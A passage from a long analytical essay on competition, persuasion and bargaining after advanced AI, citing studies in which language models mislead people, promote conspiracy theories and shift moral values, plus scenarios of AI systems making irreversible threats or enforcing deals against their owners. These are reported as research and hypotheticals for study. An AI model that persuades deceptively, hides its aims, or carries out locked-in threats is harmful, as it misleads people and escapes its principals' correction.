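The 20 per cent figure combines a guess with a simplification, which treats the future as safe if defenders have the advantage and lost if they don't. The commenter qualified it in several ways and thought serious precautions would be necessary unless people could be confident about defence. The most efficient structures for using a star's energy might be too big to dodge an attack, in which case civilisations would have to settle for less efficient ones. Locusts might also profit by setting off chain reactions, such as making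 stars explode.

Vacuum decay would be worse still. This hypothetical change in the state of empty space would, once started, spread outwards and destroy everything it reached. Based on what well-informed people had said, the commenter thought it about 40 per cent likely that advanced agents could cause it. The commenter left it out of the estimate for defence because nobody would gain resources by causing it. But a small group with nothing to lose could use it to threaten everyone, however well others had protected their borders.

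Strong defences would also make it more important to arrive first. If Bob sends out probes while Alice is still deliberating, and hers follow ten years later at the same speed, his will reach every star about ten years before hers, barring accidents, and she will find each one defended. The commenter listed a race to launch probes as a separate danger because it would penalise people who wanted to reflect. Defence can protect a slow deliberator only if she already has territory or others have agreed to keep a share for her.

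### What kind of world the winners would make

Carlsmith was unsure how bad a world full of his locusts would be, though they and Hanson's colonists sound dreadful. He came to regret the name, which makes them sound like pests. They would have to build spaceships, solve new problems and outthink intelligent rivals, so they would probably keep learning. If any sufficiently intelligent, self-reflective agent is conscious, their world would contain a great deal of consciousness. It might also be varied, with new strategies constantly replacing old ones, unlike a uniform universe of paperclips.

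He was more doubtful about other goods. Pleasure might accompany getting what one wants, but he didn't think this very likely. He questioned the idea that beauty is just good function, as in a gazelle, by pointing out that missiles aren't particularly beautiful. He compared a locust world to nature, which has plenty of life and plenty of killing. He still thought that unlimited competition could turn out very badly, and that the best futures would require people to restrain some of it.

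The 2022 essay is slightly more hopeful than the usual picture of a universe full of paperclips. If selection continues, it will work against AI systems that rigidly pursue one arbitrary goal, and the survivors may be more like an alien species than a single-purpose machine. The author guessed, without calculating, that a future under such a species would be worth about 10 per cent as much as one that humans controlled. The guess illustrates how continued competition could be bad for human values without removing everything of worth.

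A more positive case for competition is that it has already produced much of what we call good. Hanson says that competition has driven the creation of cooperative habits and institutions, and that competition and cooperation are not opposites. The Turkana cooperate closely with one another partly because they have enemies. A person who cheats everyone will have trouble finding allies, and over a long enough period most people need allies. Some of the goods Bostrom feared losing, such as friendship and trust, may survive because agents who can rely on each other spend less on guards and lawyers.

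Markets provide another example, since firms usually compete by giving people what they want. When an audience member made this point to Carlsmith, Carlsmith answered that markets satisfy people's wishes in proportion to how much money they have. A market made up entirely of unconscious AI systems could very efficiently supply one system with staples and another with paperclips. It would supply good things only as long as someone who wanted them could still pay.

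People have mostly learned to cooperate with others who could help or hurt them in return. In an online discussion of whether competition tends to produce goodness, one participant cited humans' treatment of other species as a discouraging example. Chickens can't reward us for treating them better or punish us for refusing. If AI systems do nearly all the work and the fighting, people who have withdrawn from competition to think would be in much the same position. Competition might then lead AI systems to be generous to one another without giving them any reason to be generous to those people.

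## Can persuasion be kept from becoming a form of competition?

People who had withdrawn from competition would still talk to one another, and anyone who persuaded them to change their minds would also change what happened to their land. Christiano worried more about persuasion than about unequal bargaining power, and he wasn't sure there was any clean solution.

He wanted people to deliberate together, since they need one another to settle conflicting wishes, to learn from experiences they haven't had, and to stay sane. But when Bob explains to Alice why land should hold monuments, he can leave out the price of marble or play on her fear that everyone will forget her, and Alice can do the same to him. Each then has a reason to become smarter before the other does. Alice may have planned to think slowly for ten years, but if Bob is already using an AI to write his arguments, she may let an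 AI she doesn't yet trust argue for her.

Christiano's list of ways that strategy-stealing could fail includes two separate problems with persuasion. One is that once a powerful AI obeys Alice's values, other people have a reason to change them. Bob can't easily seize her land while her AI guards it, but if he convinces her to want monuments, the AI will build them for him. The better it protects her property, the more he gains by changing her mind. An AI that simply wants paperclips doesn't have this weakness, since it has no owner to persuade.

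The other problem is that some values are more persuasive than others, even if nobody is trying to manipulate anyone. "Keep the land for your grandchildren" will probably win more converts than "keep it for the beetles" when equally honest people argue for each. That might be because it is the better view, or because most listeners care more about their grandchildren than about beetles. Protecting Alice from manipulation would not remove this advantage.

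### When argument favours the better view

A simple model with invented numbers helps to show when talking leads people towards the truth. Suppose that one of two views is better, and that everyone keeps hearing from both sides. In each exchange, someone who holds the worse view moves to the better one with a probability of 0.06, and someone who holds the better view gives it up with a probability of 0.04. If *x* is the share of people who hold the better view, it settles where arrivals equal departures:

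0.06(1 − *x*) = 0.04*x*, so *x* = 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.04) = 60 per cent.

The starting share makes no difference in the long run. If the other side now makes three times the effort, and this triples the chance of giving up the better view to 0.12, the share holding the better view falls to 0.06 / 0.18, or 33 per cent. The better view loses its majority because the other side made more effort, even though the arguments for it are as good as before. With these numbers, it keeps a majority only while the other side makes less than one and a half times as much effort as its supporters. If both sides triple their effort, the increases cancel out and the share returns to 60 per cent.

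Real people remember arguments, and someone who understands why a view is wrong may never go back to it. If nobody ever gave up the better view, everyone would eventually hold it, however large the other side's budget. A third conversation is also unlikely to persuade as much as the first. So the model probably exaggerates the effect of budgets, but two of its quantities are worth measuring: how much more persuasive the better case is, and how much more one side can talk than the other.

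### Experiments on AI persuasion

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. Models instructed to supply facts and evidence moved opinions most, by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. A month later, participants still showed about 40 per cent of the original change.

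The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' claims and rated 81 per cent of them accurate. But the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, nearly 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate. The false claims may have been a by-product of making so many claims, since telling a model to invent evidence did not make it significantly more persuasive. That is only slightly reassuring, because a speaker who just wants to win still has little reason to check whether their claims are true.

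A big computing budget gave less of an advantage than one might fear. The researchers trained a model to predict which replies would persuade people, and used it to choose replies for a small, freely available model. The small model then did at least as well as a much larger commercial one. So Bob might be able to try this on Alice without being rich, and so might thousands of other people.

A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve their results. The AI lost its advantage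 over the coached debaters only when the researchers made it write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters did. It then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

The same study tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and talking to AI raised it by about 21 pence.

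Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders or on donations. A single conversation is therefore unlikely to permanently change how Alice uses her land. But Bob's AI could talk to her every day for thirty years, and the experiments did not test whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase a change.

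Persuasive AI can also correct mistaken beliefs. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that talking to an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, which many psychologists had thought nearly immune to evidence. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) replicated the result in two experiments with 2,193 Americans. In the second, participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and rated their confidence in it. After an AI argued against it, their average confidence fell from 80.5 to 65.9 out of 100. Among people who talked to an AI about an unrelated subject, it fell by 1.4 points.

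The first experiment removed parts of the treatment to see which mattered. Neither warning people that the AI would try to change their minds nor presenting the conversation as a debate detectably weakened the effect, although the experiment could have missed moderate differences. When the researchers told the AI to persuade without facts or reasoned argument, the average drop was only 3.8 points, compared with 10.9 in the standard version. These people seem to have changed their minds largely because they heard relevant evidence, which is how deliberation should work.

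The same method also works for falsehoods. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had an AI argue for or against it. In the first of four experiments, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, arguing against the theory lowered belief by 12.1 points and arguing for it raised belief by 13.6. The difference between the two effects was not statistically significant. Participants rated the misleading arguments as stronger.

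The ordinary version of GPT-4o was about as good at misleading people. But when the researchers told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments, its effect in favour of conspiracy theories fell by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points, while its effect against them stayed at about 11. Part of the fall came from conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory as instructed.

We can put these results into the earlier model if we crudely use the changes in belief in place of the probabilities. Without the accuracy rule, the true view has almost no advantage, so the side that makes more effort wins. With the rule, the case for the true view is about 2.4 times as persuasive as the other side's. The true view would end up with 71 per cent of people if both sides made equal effort, and 45 per cent if the other side made three times as much. An accuracy rule could therefore help a great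 deal and still not be enough against a much larger campaign.

### Changing opinions and changing values

Someone can change her mind about a road toll because she has learned how much traffic it would prevent, without any change in what she cares about. Most of the experiments above concern opinions of this kind, or beliefs about whether some event took place, so they don't show that an AI could make Alice stop caring about forests.

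In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 124 people to judge 20 moral dilemmas. A week later, each participant discussed the same dilemmas with one of two chatbots. One argued from moral rules, such as a ban on deliberately sacrificing an innocent person, and the other argued for whatever would produce the best overall consequences. Participants moved towards their chatbot's approach. Two weeks after the conversations, the two groups still differed by 0.53 standard deviations in how much they followed rules and by 0.73 in how much they weighed consequences.

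Two weeks is short compared with the ten months over which most of the political effects faded, and people may have remembered arguments about those particular dilemmas. People can also change their answer to a trolley problem without changing how they treat their family and neighbours. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports even larger shifts, which grew over two weeks, but the experiment had only 53 participants. The chatbot did not change how severely people thought wrongdoers should be punished, which might suggest that something narrower than their values had changed. It is still worrying that participants did not realise the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and found it no more convincing than a chatbot that wasn't.

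Deep values may therefore be harder to change than opinions about tolls, but the evidence is too thin to rely on. Persuasion might also work through several small changes, so that Alice never notices a large one. If Bob persuades her that monuments shelter rare birds, that forests catch fire, and that her grandmother loved marble, she may give him what he wants without revising what she thinks is valuable.

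### Deliberating apart and meeting again

The simplest protection is for Alice and Bob to stop discussing their values and deliberate separately, perhaps for a very long time. Christiano thought they might still be able to trade and cooperate in other ways, but they could not really learn from each other. Each might also drift into errors that the other would have spotted. To reach any common decision, they will eventually have to meet again.

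By then, either of them may have decided to treat the other as an opponent. Alice can't see what happened in Bob's community while they were apart, and a hostile Bob would take care to sound friendly. Christiano thought that if one of them had turned hostile, the two might find it very hard to negotiate in good faith until technology had mostly stopped advancing.

Another invented example shows how suspicion can stop a good argument from working. Bob begins by thinking it 50 per cent likely that Alice's view about forests is right. He reckons that if she is honest, she will bring him a convincing argument 80 per cent of the time if her view is right, and 20 per cent of the time if it is wrong. If she is a manipulator with a powerful AI, she will always bring a convincing argument. Let *h* be the probability he gives to her being honest. After he hears a convincing argument, the probability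 he should give to her view is

(1 − 0.2*h*) / (2 − *h*).

If Bob is certain that Alice is honest, his confidence in her claim comes to 80 per cent. If he thinks there is only a one in ten chance that she is honest, it comes to about 52 per cent, so he has hardly changed his mind. Alice may be both honest and right, but Bob isn't being stubborn, because he knows that a manipulator would have sounded just as convincing.

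The better manipulators become, the less anyone can infer from a convincing argument. In a comment on the 2021 essay, one reader worried that persuasion could block deliberation altogether in this way. Small communities whose members trust one another could go on thinking together, but mistrust would prevent them from passing what they learned to outsiders. For example, a community might discover why some common practice is terribly cruel but fail to convince outsiders, who would suspect a clever group of manipulating them into giving something up.

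In *Change My View*, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia explain how the same evidence can even drive reasonable people further apart when they trust different sources. They give the example of the 2018 United States Senate hearing at which Christine Blasey Ford accused Brett Kavanaugh, a Supreme Court nominee, of sexual assault. Beforehand, 42 per cent of people told pollsters they didn't know whom to believe. Afterwards only 22 per cent said so, but 73 per cent of Democrats believed Ford and 74 per cent of Republicans believed Kavanaugh. More shared evidence might likewise fail to bring Alice and Bob closer to agreement if each has spent a century learning to distrust the other's experts.

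Freeborn and colleagues suggest starting with points both sides can agree on. In 3,051 discussions on an online forum where people invite others to change their minds, replies were more likely to succeed if they made concessions or showed empathy, and less likely if they directly challenged the other person's assumptions. This seems to conflict with the experiments in which facts worked best. But the forum data show only correlations, and a language model labelled the replies with limited human checking. People may also produce more evidence when they are already losing. Even if concessions do help persuade people, a manipulator can make them too.

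*Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, by the political scientist Andrew Little, gives a more general list of five reasons to listen to someone who is openly trying to persuade you: the message would be harder to send if it were false, the two sides want the same thing, the listener can verify the information, the speaker has a reputation to protect, or the speaker has committed in advance to a way of reporting what they find. Bob could use some of these. Alice might stake 20 acres on a prediction about rainfall, and he could check her claim about the village well himself. But neither a bet nor a measurement can settle whether forests matter for their own sake. A reputation needs regular dealings, which the separation ended, and Bob doubts that he and Alice still want the same things.

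*Robust Communication* (2025) gives a formal reason to take that doubt seriously. In its model, Alice cannot persuade Bob if her preferences are independent of his, meaning that whether something is good for Bob has no bearing on whether she wants it. Alice and Bob would therefore benefit from keeping some shared interests while they are apart. Continuing to trade might be enough to give each a reason to want the other to do well.

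Christiano mentioned some more exotic ways to rebuild trust. Alice and Bob could show each other details of their histories, so each could see how the other had reached their conclusions. Or each could join a new community, set up for the purpose, whose origins both sides knew. But a sufficiently good AI might be able to fake a history, so they would probably have to agree on how to keep the records before they parted.

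### Agreeing on limits

If Alice and Bob keep talking instead, they could promise not to manipulate each other or race to become smarter. A larger society could adopt similar norms, or divide into communities with their own rules. Christiano thought people might want to agree on such rules early, particularly if they began to suspect someone of manipulating the social contract to gain power.

Any such rule would disadvantage some people. A ban on political advertising hurts whoever can afford the most advertisements, and a ban on shouting hurts people whose views are most persuasive when shouted. Christiano expected people with these advantages to use them while they still could to prevent the rules from being adopted, so the contest over what counts as fair persuasion would take place before any rules governed it.

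The experiments on conspiracy theories suggest that a ban on lying would do some good, but people can also mislead with true statements. In the theory of Bayesian persuasion, developed by the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, a speaker chooses in advance what information to reveal, and a perfectly rational listener who knows about this choice may still do what the speaker wants.

For example, suppose 30 of Bob's 100 plots are suitable for trees, and he will plant a plot only if it is at least 50 per cent likely to be suitable. Without more information, he plants nothing. Alice, who wants as much forest as possible, offers to have the soil tested. She designs a test that labels all 30 suitable plots "promising", along with 30 of the 70 unsuitable ones. Bob knows how the test works. Half of the 60 promising plots are suitable, so he plants all 60. Alice has told no lies and Bob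 has made no mistake, but he has planted twice as many plots as he would have if she had told him which ones were suitable.

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used this theory to test language models and found that more capable ones generally got larger gains from persuasion. Training also made a small model much better at it. The listeners were language models too, so the experiments provide little evidence of how well the techniques would work on people. The results do suggest that developers could train AI systems to choose what to reveal, and such selective disclosure would not break a rule against false statements.

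A limit on quantity might be easier to enforce, because anyone can count words, but judging whether someone has left out an important fact requires knowing the subject. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, limiting the AI to human speed and length removed its advantage over coached debaters. In the simple model, requiring both sides to make equal effort would bring the better view back from 33 per cent to 60. But the limit would have to apply to the whole campaign, since Bob could otherwise send Alice a hundred brief messages from a hundred accounts. It would also slow down people with something true and complicated to explain.

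### AI that screens messages

Alice could instead have her own AI read whatever Bob sends before she sees it. If his AI makes 37 claims in 15 minutes, she can't check them all, but her AI can. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, listeners were about as likely to think their partner had lied or made things up whether few or many of the partner's claims were false. A good screening system could also tell her what the message left out, such as the 30 unsuitable plots behind Alice's own soil test.

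Deciding what the system should block is harder. If it stops every message likely to change her values, she will learn nothing from anyone who disagrees with her. If it lets through only the changes she would approve of after long reflection, it has to predict where that reflection would lead, which is what she is trying to find out. A more modest system could pass on every message with a note saying who sent it, what they want, and which facts they chose not to mention. Costello and colleagues found that people who knew the AI meant to change their minds still responded to its facts, which is mildly encouraging because it suggests that an honest speaker would lose little from the note.

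Corrections are a form of persuasion too. After the first experiment in which an AI promoted conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues told participants that the AI had misled them, and had another AI rebut its false claims. Belief in the theories fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below its level before the experiment. This was probably an improvement, because fact-checking found that about nine in ten of the theories were false. But if Alice's system undid Bob's influence and pushed her a little further towards forests than where she started, no fact-checker could tell her whether her new position was better.

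The company that builds the system would therefore have considerable influence over her. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that suppliers of persuasive AI could gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone has equal access to the models. A supplier of screening systems could do the same by deciding which arguments to flag as manipulative. Developers already make very different choices. When Costello and colleagues asked four leading models to promote conspiracy theories, GPT-5.2 complied in 21 per cent of conversations, while the other three complied in 88 to 97 per cent. Alice could run systems from several companies and read for herself any message on which they disagreed, but this would help only if the companies didn't share a bias.

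## How does unequal power affect moral agreements?

Alice and Bob may talk honestly for years and still disagree. If she wants forests and he wants monuments, they will have to compromise, and the terms will depend partly on what each could do without the other's consent.

Christiano worried that Alice and Bob would wait too long to promise to treat each other with respect. When they start talking, neither knows who will end up more powerful, so both would gladly make that promise. But they talk at a comfortable pace while their AI systems compete at full speed. Before they have agreed on anything, it may become clear that Alice has vastly more influence. She then has little to gain from exchanging promises with Bob, and they can't go back to not knowing. They could hurry, but a precise agreement made quickly may be far from what they would have reached by thinking carefully.

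### Agreeing before anyone has won

Suppose Alice and a rival have an even chance of winning a contest, and the winner gets everything. Suppose also that each values an outcome at the square root of their share, so having everything is worth 1 and having nothing is worth 0. The contest is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 to each of them. An equal split is worth √0.5, or about 0.71, so both prefer to agree to one beforehand. Once Alice has won, splitting equally would take her from 1 to 0.71, so she has no selfish reason to share.

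The odds affect the terms even before the contest ends. If Alice's chance of winning is *p*, the contest is worth *p* to her, so she will accept any share above *p*². Bob will accept any share above (1 − *p*)². The part left over for them to bargain about is

1 − *p*² − (1 − *p*)² = 2*p*(1 − *p*).

If Alice and Bob are equally likely to win, half of the total is left to bargain over after each gets the minimum they would accept. If Alice has a 90 per cent chance of winning, only 18 per cent is left, because she insists on at least 81 per cent and Bob would accept as little as 1 per cent. Alice would reject an equal split if her chance of winning were above about 71 per cent.

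*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, applies the same reasoning to the United States and China. In its example, one country will end up with 10,000 units of resources and the other with 1, and each values every doubling of its resources equally. If each had an even chance of winning, a guaranteed 100 units would be as good to either country as the contest, while an equal split would give each 5,000.

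Forethought also shows that waiting reduces the expected gain from a deal, even when one side is already ahead. In the square-root example, if Alice has an 80 per cent chance of winning, 32 per cent of everything is left to bargain over. If news is about to move her chance to either 60 or 100 per cent, with equal probability, the amount left will either rise to 48 per cent or fall to zero. The average is 24 per cent, down from 32.

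All this assumes the two sides agree about the odds. If Alice and Bob each believe they have a 75 per cent chance of winning, each will demand at least 56 per cent, and no division can satisfy them both. Early uncertainty helps only if both sides estimate the odds the same way, and people about to compete are often optimistic about their own chances.

### Which moral views benefit from an early agreement

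Now suppose that value is proportional to a person's share. The contest and an equal split are both worth 0.5 to each person, so neither person has a reason to prefer one to the other. An agreement can still help by avoiding waste. If fighting would destroy a fifth of the resources, the contest is worth only 0.4 to each, and both would prefer any split that gives each of them between 40 and 60 per cent. They could also gain by trading if Alice cares more about wet land and Bob cares more about land with good stone.

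The square-root case fits someone who wants a home, a safe community and the survival of her religion, since a modest share would give her most of that. The proportional case fits a total utilitarian, who thinks that twice as many equally happy lives are twice as good. But selfish people can also have wishes that no amount of resources would satisfy. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives the examples of wanting ever more blissful copies of oneself, or ever more shrines to one's own image. Even someone with ordinary tastes may become so rich that only her insatiable wishes are left unmet. So delay could make people harder to satisfy even if nobody pulled ahead of the others.

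### Real and imagined ignorance

To work out what would be fair, John Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that these people know nothing about their own characteristics or their social and historical circumstances, so they cannot favour themselves.

The economist John Harsanyi had used a similar idea earlier but drew a different conclusion from it. Suppose one arrangement gives one person a wellbeing of 90 and another person 10, while a second gives each of them 40. Harsanyi thought that people who didn't know which position they would occupy should treat both as equally likely. They would then choose the first arrangement, which averages 50. Rawls thought they should protect whoever ends up worst off, which roughly means choosing the second. Harsanyi (1975)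 argued in *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality?* that Rawls's rule leads to absurd decisions. Gustafsson (2018) notes in *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance* that much of the later debate is about whether Rawls can stop the people behind the veil from using probabilities.

Alice and Bob have a motive to agree because their ignorance is real. The philosophers' imagined ignorance provides a standard of fairness but no motive to agree. After winning, Alice can imagine not knowing who she is and conclude that an equal split would have been fair, but still keep everything.

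Real ignorance doesn't guarantee a fair agreement either. Alice may have a 90 per cent chance of winning because her grandparents stole land from Bob's, and she will still insist on her 81 per cent. Rawls rejected such bargains. In a passage quoted in Otsuka's *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (2025), he wrote that a fair agreement must eliminate the bargaining advantages that build up over a society's history, and that "threat advantage" is not the basis of political justice. But an agreement that ignored Alice's strength altogether might give her less than she expects from the contest, in which case she wouldn't sign.

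### Threats and the disagreement point

The mathematician John Nash proposed the standard theory of how strength affects a bargain. Only two things matter in his model, as Kibris (2008) explains: the payoffs that the two sides could reach by agreeing, and the disagreement point, which is what each would get without an agreement. If *u* stands for what a person gets from the agreement and *d* for what they would get without one, Nash's solution is the agreement that makes

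(*u*<sub>Alice</sub> − *d*<sub>Alice</sub>) × (*u*<sub>Bob</sub> − *d*<sub>Bob</sub>)

as large as possible. When both value land in proportion to its area, each gets what they would have had anyway, plus half of whatever the agreement saves. It makes no difference whether Alice's strong position comes from hard work or theft.

Being easy to satisfy is a disadvantage under Nash's solution. If the contest has even odds, but Alice values a share at its square root while Bob values his in proportion to its size, the solution gives her about 37 per cent and him 63. She is still better off than if they had fought, since 37 per cent is worth about 0.61 to her and the contest was worth 0.5.

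Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the theory to cases where people can make threats. Suppose Alice represents 90 families and Bob represents ten, and they are dividing 100 acres. Without an agreement, her side would hold 80 acres, his would hold 8, and the other 12 would go to waste. Sharing those 12 equally gives her families 86 acres and his 14. Now suppose Bob threatens to poison the river if they don't agree, which would leave her side with 20 usable acres and his with 4. An agreement would then save 76 acres, and adding half of that to each side gives her families 58 acres and his 42. The threat triples the land Bob's families receive, though they are only a tenth of the total, and carrying it out would leave them with 4 fewer acres and Alice's families with 60 fewer than if there were simply no agreement.

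The threat works only if Alice believes it. Bob would gain nothing by poisoning the river, so she might call his bluff. The threat would be more convincing if an AI had irreversible instructions to carry it out. But if both sides can make such commitments, they may make incompatible ones. In a research agenda on conflict between AI systems, the Center on Long-Term Risk describes two systems that each lock in a demand for 60 per cent of some resource before learning that the other has done the same.

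People with moral concerns are especially easy to threaten. If Alice cares about animals and Bob doesn't, he can demand some of her land in return for not mistreating them, but she can't make the same threat to him. Forethought points out that people with the right moral view may also be less willing to make threats themselves, so they could lose most of their resources even if nobody carried out a threat.

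The Center on Long-Term Risk hopes to make failed bargains less destructive through "safe Pareto improvements", changes to how people bargain that leave everyone better off whatever their original strategies were. For example, Alice could design her AI to care about a harmless object, such as a computer file, and to give in to threats against the file as readily as to threats against the river. Bob would then do slightly better by threatening the file, because he would lose less by deleting it. If bargaining broke down, he would delete the file and everyone would still have clean water. Both sides could also agree to simulate a war and honour the result.

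These methods deliberately leave bargaining power unchanged, so Bob's ten families would still get about 42 acres. Alice would also have to worry that Bob might demand more once a breakdown would do less damage. The Center considers it an open question under what conditions each side would want to take part.

### Hiding the result

Christiano had two ideas for preserving the ignorance that makes a respectful agreement attractive, and he called them "pretty weird".

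One option is for Alice and Bob to quickly make a very small agreement that neither will look at the result of the competition until they have reached a proper agreement. Or they could let the competition finish and then divide resources according to an accurate prediction of what they would have agreed to if they had never seen the result.

A small agreement of this kind avoids some of the danger of making a large one too soon. Forethought gives the example of Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people quickly sold them for very little, and a few insiders became very rich. Forethought suggests safeguards such as limiting how much of their future resources people can commit, perhaps to 10 per cent, and cancelling deals that were clearly unwise when people made them. Owen Cotton-Barratt, commenting on finm's *Should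 we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), a forum summary of the paper, went further and suggested settling only the general principles of exchange now and trusting wiser people later to interpret them fairly.

Alice would struggle to stay ignorant for long. She might guess the result from how well guarded her house is, or from whether Bob's AI has stopped causing trouble. Her own AI would certainly have this information, and once she had won, she would benefit from being told. She would have to forbid her AI in advance from telling her, and from obeying her if she changed her mind. This would be a serious restriction to place on a system that controls everything she owns.

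Refusing information can also be an aggressive move. DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), describes an agent that stops receiving information about its rival's commitments, to show the rival that high demands won't influence it. The rival may do the same, and then neither can back down in time. So Alice and Bob should avoid learning who is winning but still be able to hear each other's demands.

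### Simulating the loser

In Christiano's other idea, Alice wins and waits for technology to improve greatly. She then simulates what Bob would have done if he had won. If both of them would do this carefully enough, Alice can't tell whether she is the real winner or a simulation that Bob is running to decide how generous to be to her. She can talk to the simulated Bob, who is just as unsure whether he is simulated.

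Let *q* be the probability Alice gives to being the real winner. If she keeps everything, the real Alice gets everything if she is the real winner and nothing if she is a simulation, assuming that Bob copies her simulated choice. With square-root values, keeping everything is therefore worth *q*. Sharing equally is worth 0.71 whether or not she is real, so she should share if *q* is below about 71 per cent. With proportional values, sharing is worth only 0.5, so she should keep everything if *q* is above 50 per cent.

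The calculation depends on what Alice believes Bob would have done. If she thinks he would have taken the land without running a simulation, she can be nearly certain that she is real. Nobody could have punished him for skipping the simulation. There is also no way to check that Alice has simulated Bob honestly, rather than producing a version of him who accepts very little. An accurate simulation might also be a conscious person, with an interest in what happens after the negotiation.

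### What would make the winner keep the agreement

Both ideas require some way to bind the winner. In an online comment, Wei Dai was puzzled that anyone would want to bind their later self, who will know more. DiGiovanni replied that the later self also has different incentives. They were discussing a driver who rescues a stranded traveller in return for a promise of payment. Once the traveller reaches a cash machine, he would be better off not paying. Alice is in the same position after her victory, and she is tempted to break her word because of what she now knows.

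Forethought considers several ways to enforce an early deal between great powers, which could also apply to Alice and Bob. The two could grow in step, so that neither ever became strong enough to ignore the other's retaliation. Each could give control to AI systems that would enforce the terms even against their owner, or they could build an independent enforcer together. All of these have to be in place before anyone wins, and someone who secretly built up a decisive advantage could defeat them. Growing in step also limits the competition itself, so it is closer to a partial pause than to decoupling. A reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* objected that powerful parties have often broken earlier deals. Forethought leaned towards thinking enforcement was possible but was fairly unsure.

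### Trading with people who disagree

If no early agreement holds, people might still make deals later. *Convergence and Compromise* examines how much such deals could accomplish, assuming that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value.

Forethought doubts that most people will come to share the right moral view and act on it. Much of today's agreement is about things like health and wealth, which are useful for almost any purpose. Once everybody has plenty of both, someone who values only pleasure and someone who values getting what one wants may prefer very different lives. People have also done little moral reflection so far, and their views may move further apart as they do more.

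The argument doesn't depend much on whether moral truth exists independently of what people think. If it does, it may be so strange that people who learn it don't want to act on it. If it doesn't, there is little reason to expect people who start with different intuitions and ideas about how to reflect to reach exactly the same moral views. Better advice from AI might correct their factual mistakes without bringing them to full agreement.

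Forethought is more hopeful about moral trade, in which people with different values make exchanges that each thinks will improve the world. If most people wanted a comfortable, familiar society and a minority wanted as many happy lives as possible, the majority could take the Milky Way and the minority could take all the other galaxies within reach. Both would get nearly everything they wanted. People who value bliss and people who value wisdom might share a society whose members have both. Trade works less well between people who value outcomes in proportion to the resources devoted to them, unless one project can serve both sides. Two religious groups that each want the whole universe to worship their own god have little to offer each other, even though their values look similar.

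The hopeful case requires that some people with power hold roughly the right view and want to act on it, so power must not belong to so few people that none of them does. A majority must not be able to ban whatever a minority values most. People also need to prevent threats, because on many moral views a small amount of deliberate harm could outweigh a great deal of good. Forethought says it has not studied threats in depth. Even without threats, it doesn't expect trade to produce a nearly ideal future if the right view is one on which value keeps rising in proportion to resources. The considered guess of William MacAskill, one of its researchers, is now that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, is 5 to 10 per cent of what it could be, up from an earlier guess of less than 1 per cent.

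Trade and extortion can also be hard to tell apart. If Bob already runs a factory farm that earns him £100 a year, and Alice pays him £200 a year to close it, both are better off by their own standards. But if he opened the farm only because he knew she would pay, she would rather never have met him. Whether the deal is trade or extortion depends on what Bob would have done if Alice hadn't cared, and he has a reason to misreport that.

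Moral trade also requires each side to have something the other wants. If Alice has taken everything, Bob has nothing to offer. But if he keeps even 1 per cent of the land, he may be able to trade for the protection of things he cares about and she doesn't, especially if she gives up little by protecting them.

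## Would deliberation go astray without competition to correct it?

Suppose Alice and Bob make a fair agreement early, and it holds. Each keeps a secure share of the land, neither can threaten the other, and their AI systems warn them about manipulation. They can now think for as long as they like, even if they think badly, because no rival will gain an advantage from their mistakes. Christiano found the loss of this competitive discipline one of the frightening parts of his own proposal, and Wei Dai worried about it more than he did.

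### People whom competition would normally correct

Christiano gave three examples. Alice doesn't care what happens to her resources and never wants to think seriously about it. Bob's community reasons so poorly that it keeps getting facts wrong and reaches insane conclusions about what to do with its wealth. Charlie is careless, so over a long enough period he is bound to build a misaligned AI, drive himself mad, or do something similar. Normally, Alice would lose ground to people who cared more about future influence, Bob's community to people with more accurate beliefs, and Charlie to more careful people. If their resources were secure, all three could spend vast amounts on projects that nobody really likes.

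Competition wouldn't necessarily make any of them think better. In the earlier farming example, Bob lost 40 acres and still trusted his omens, so competition only reduced how much land he could misuse.

Competition also corrects some mistakes much better than others. Bob's crops fail if he misjudges the rainfall, but his costs go down if he wrongly decides that his animals can't suffer. In careless Alice's case, the problem is instead that the people who replace her will be those who most want influence, and some of them may want it for its own sake.

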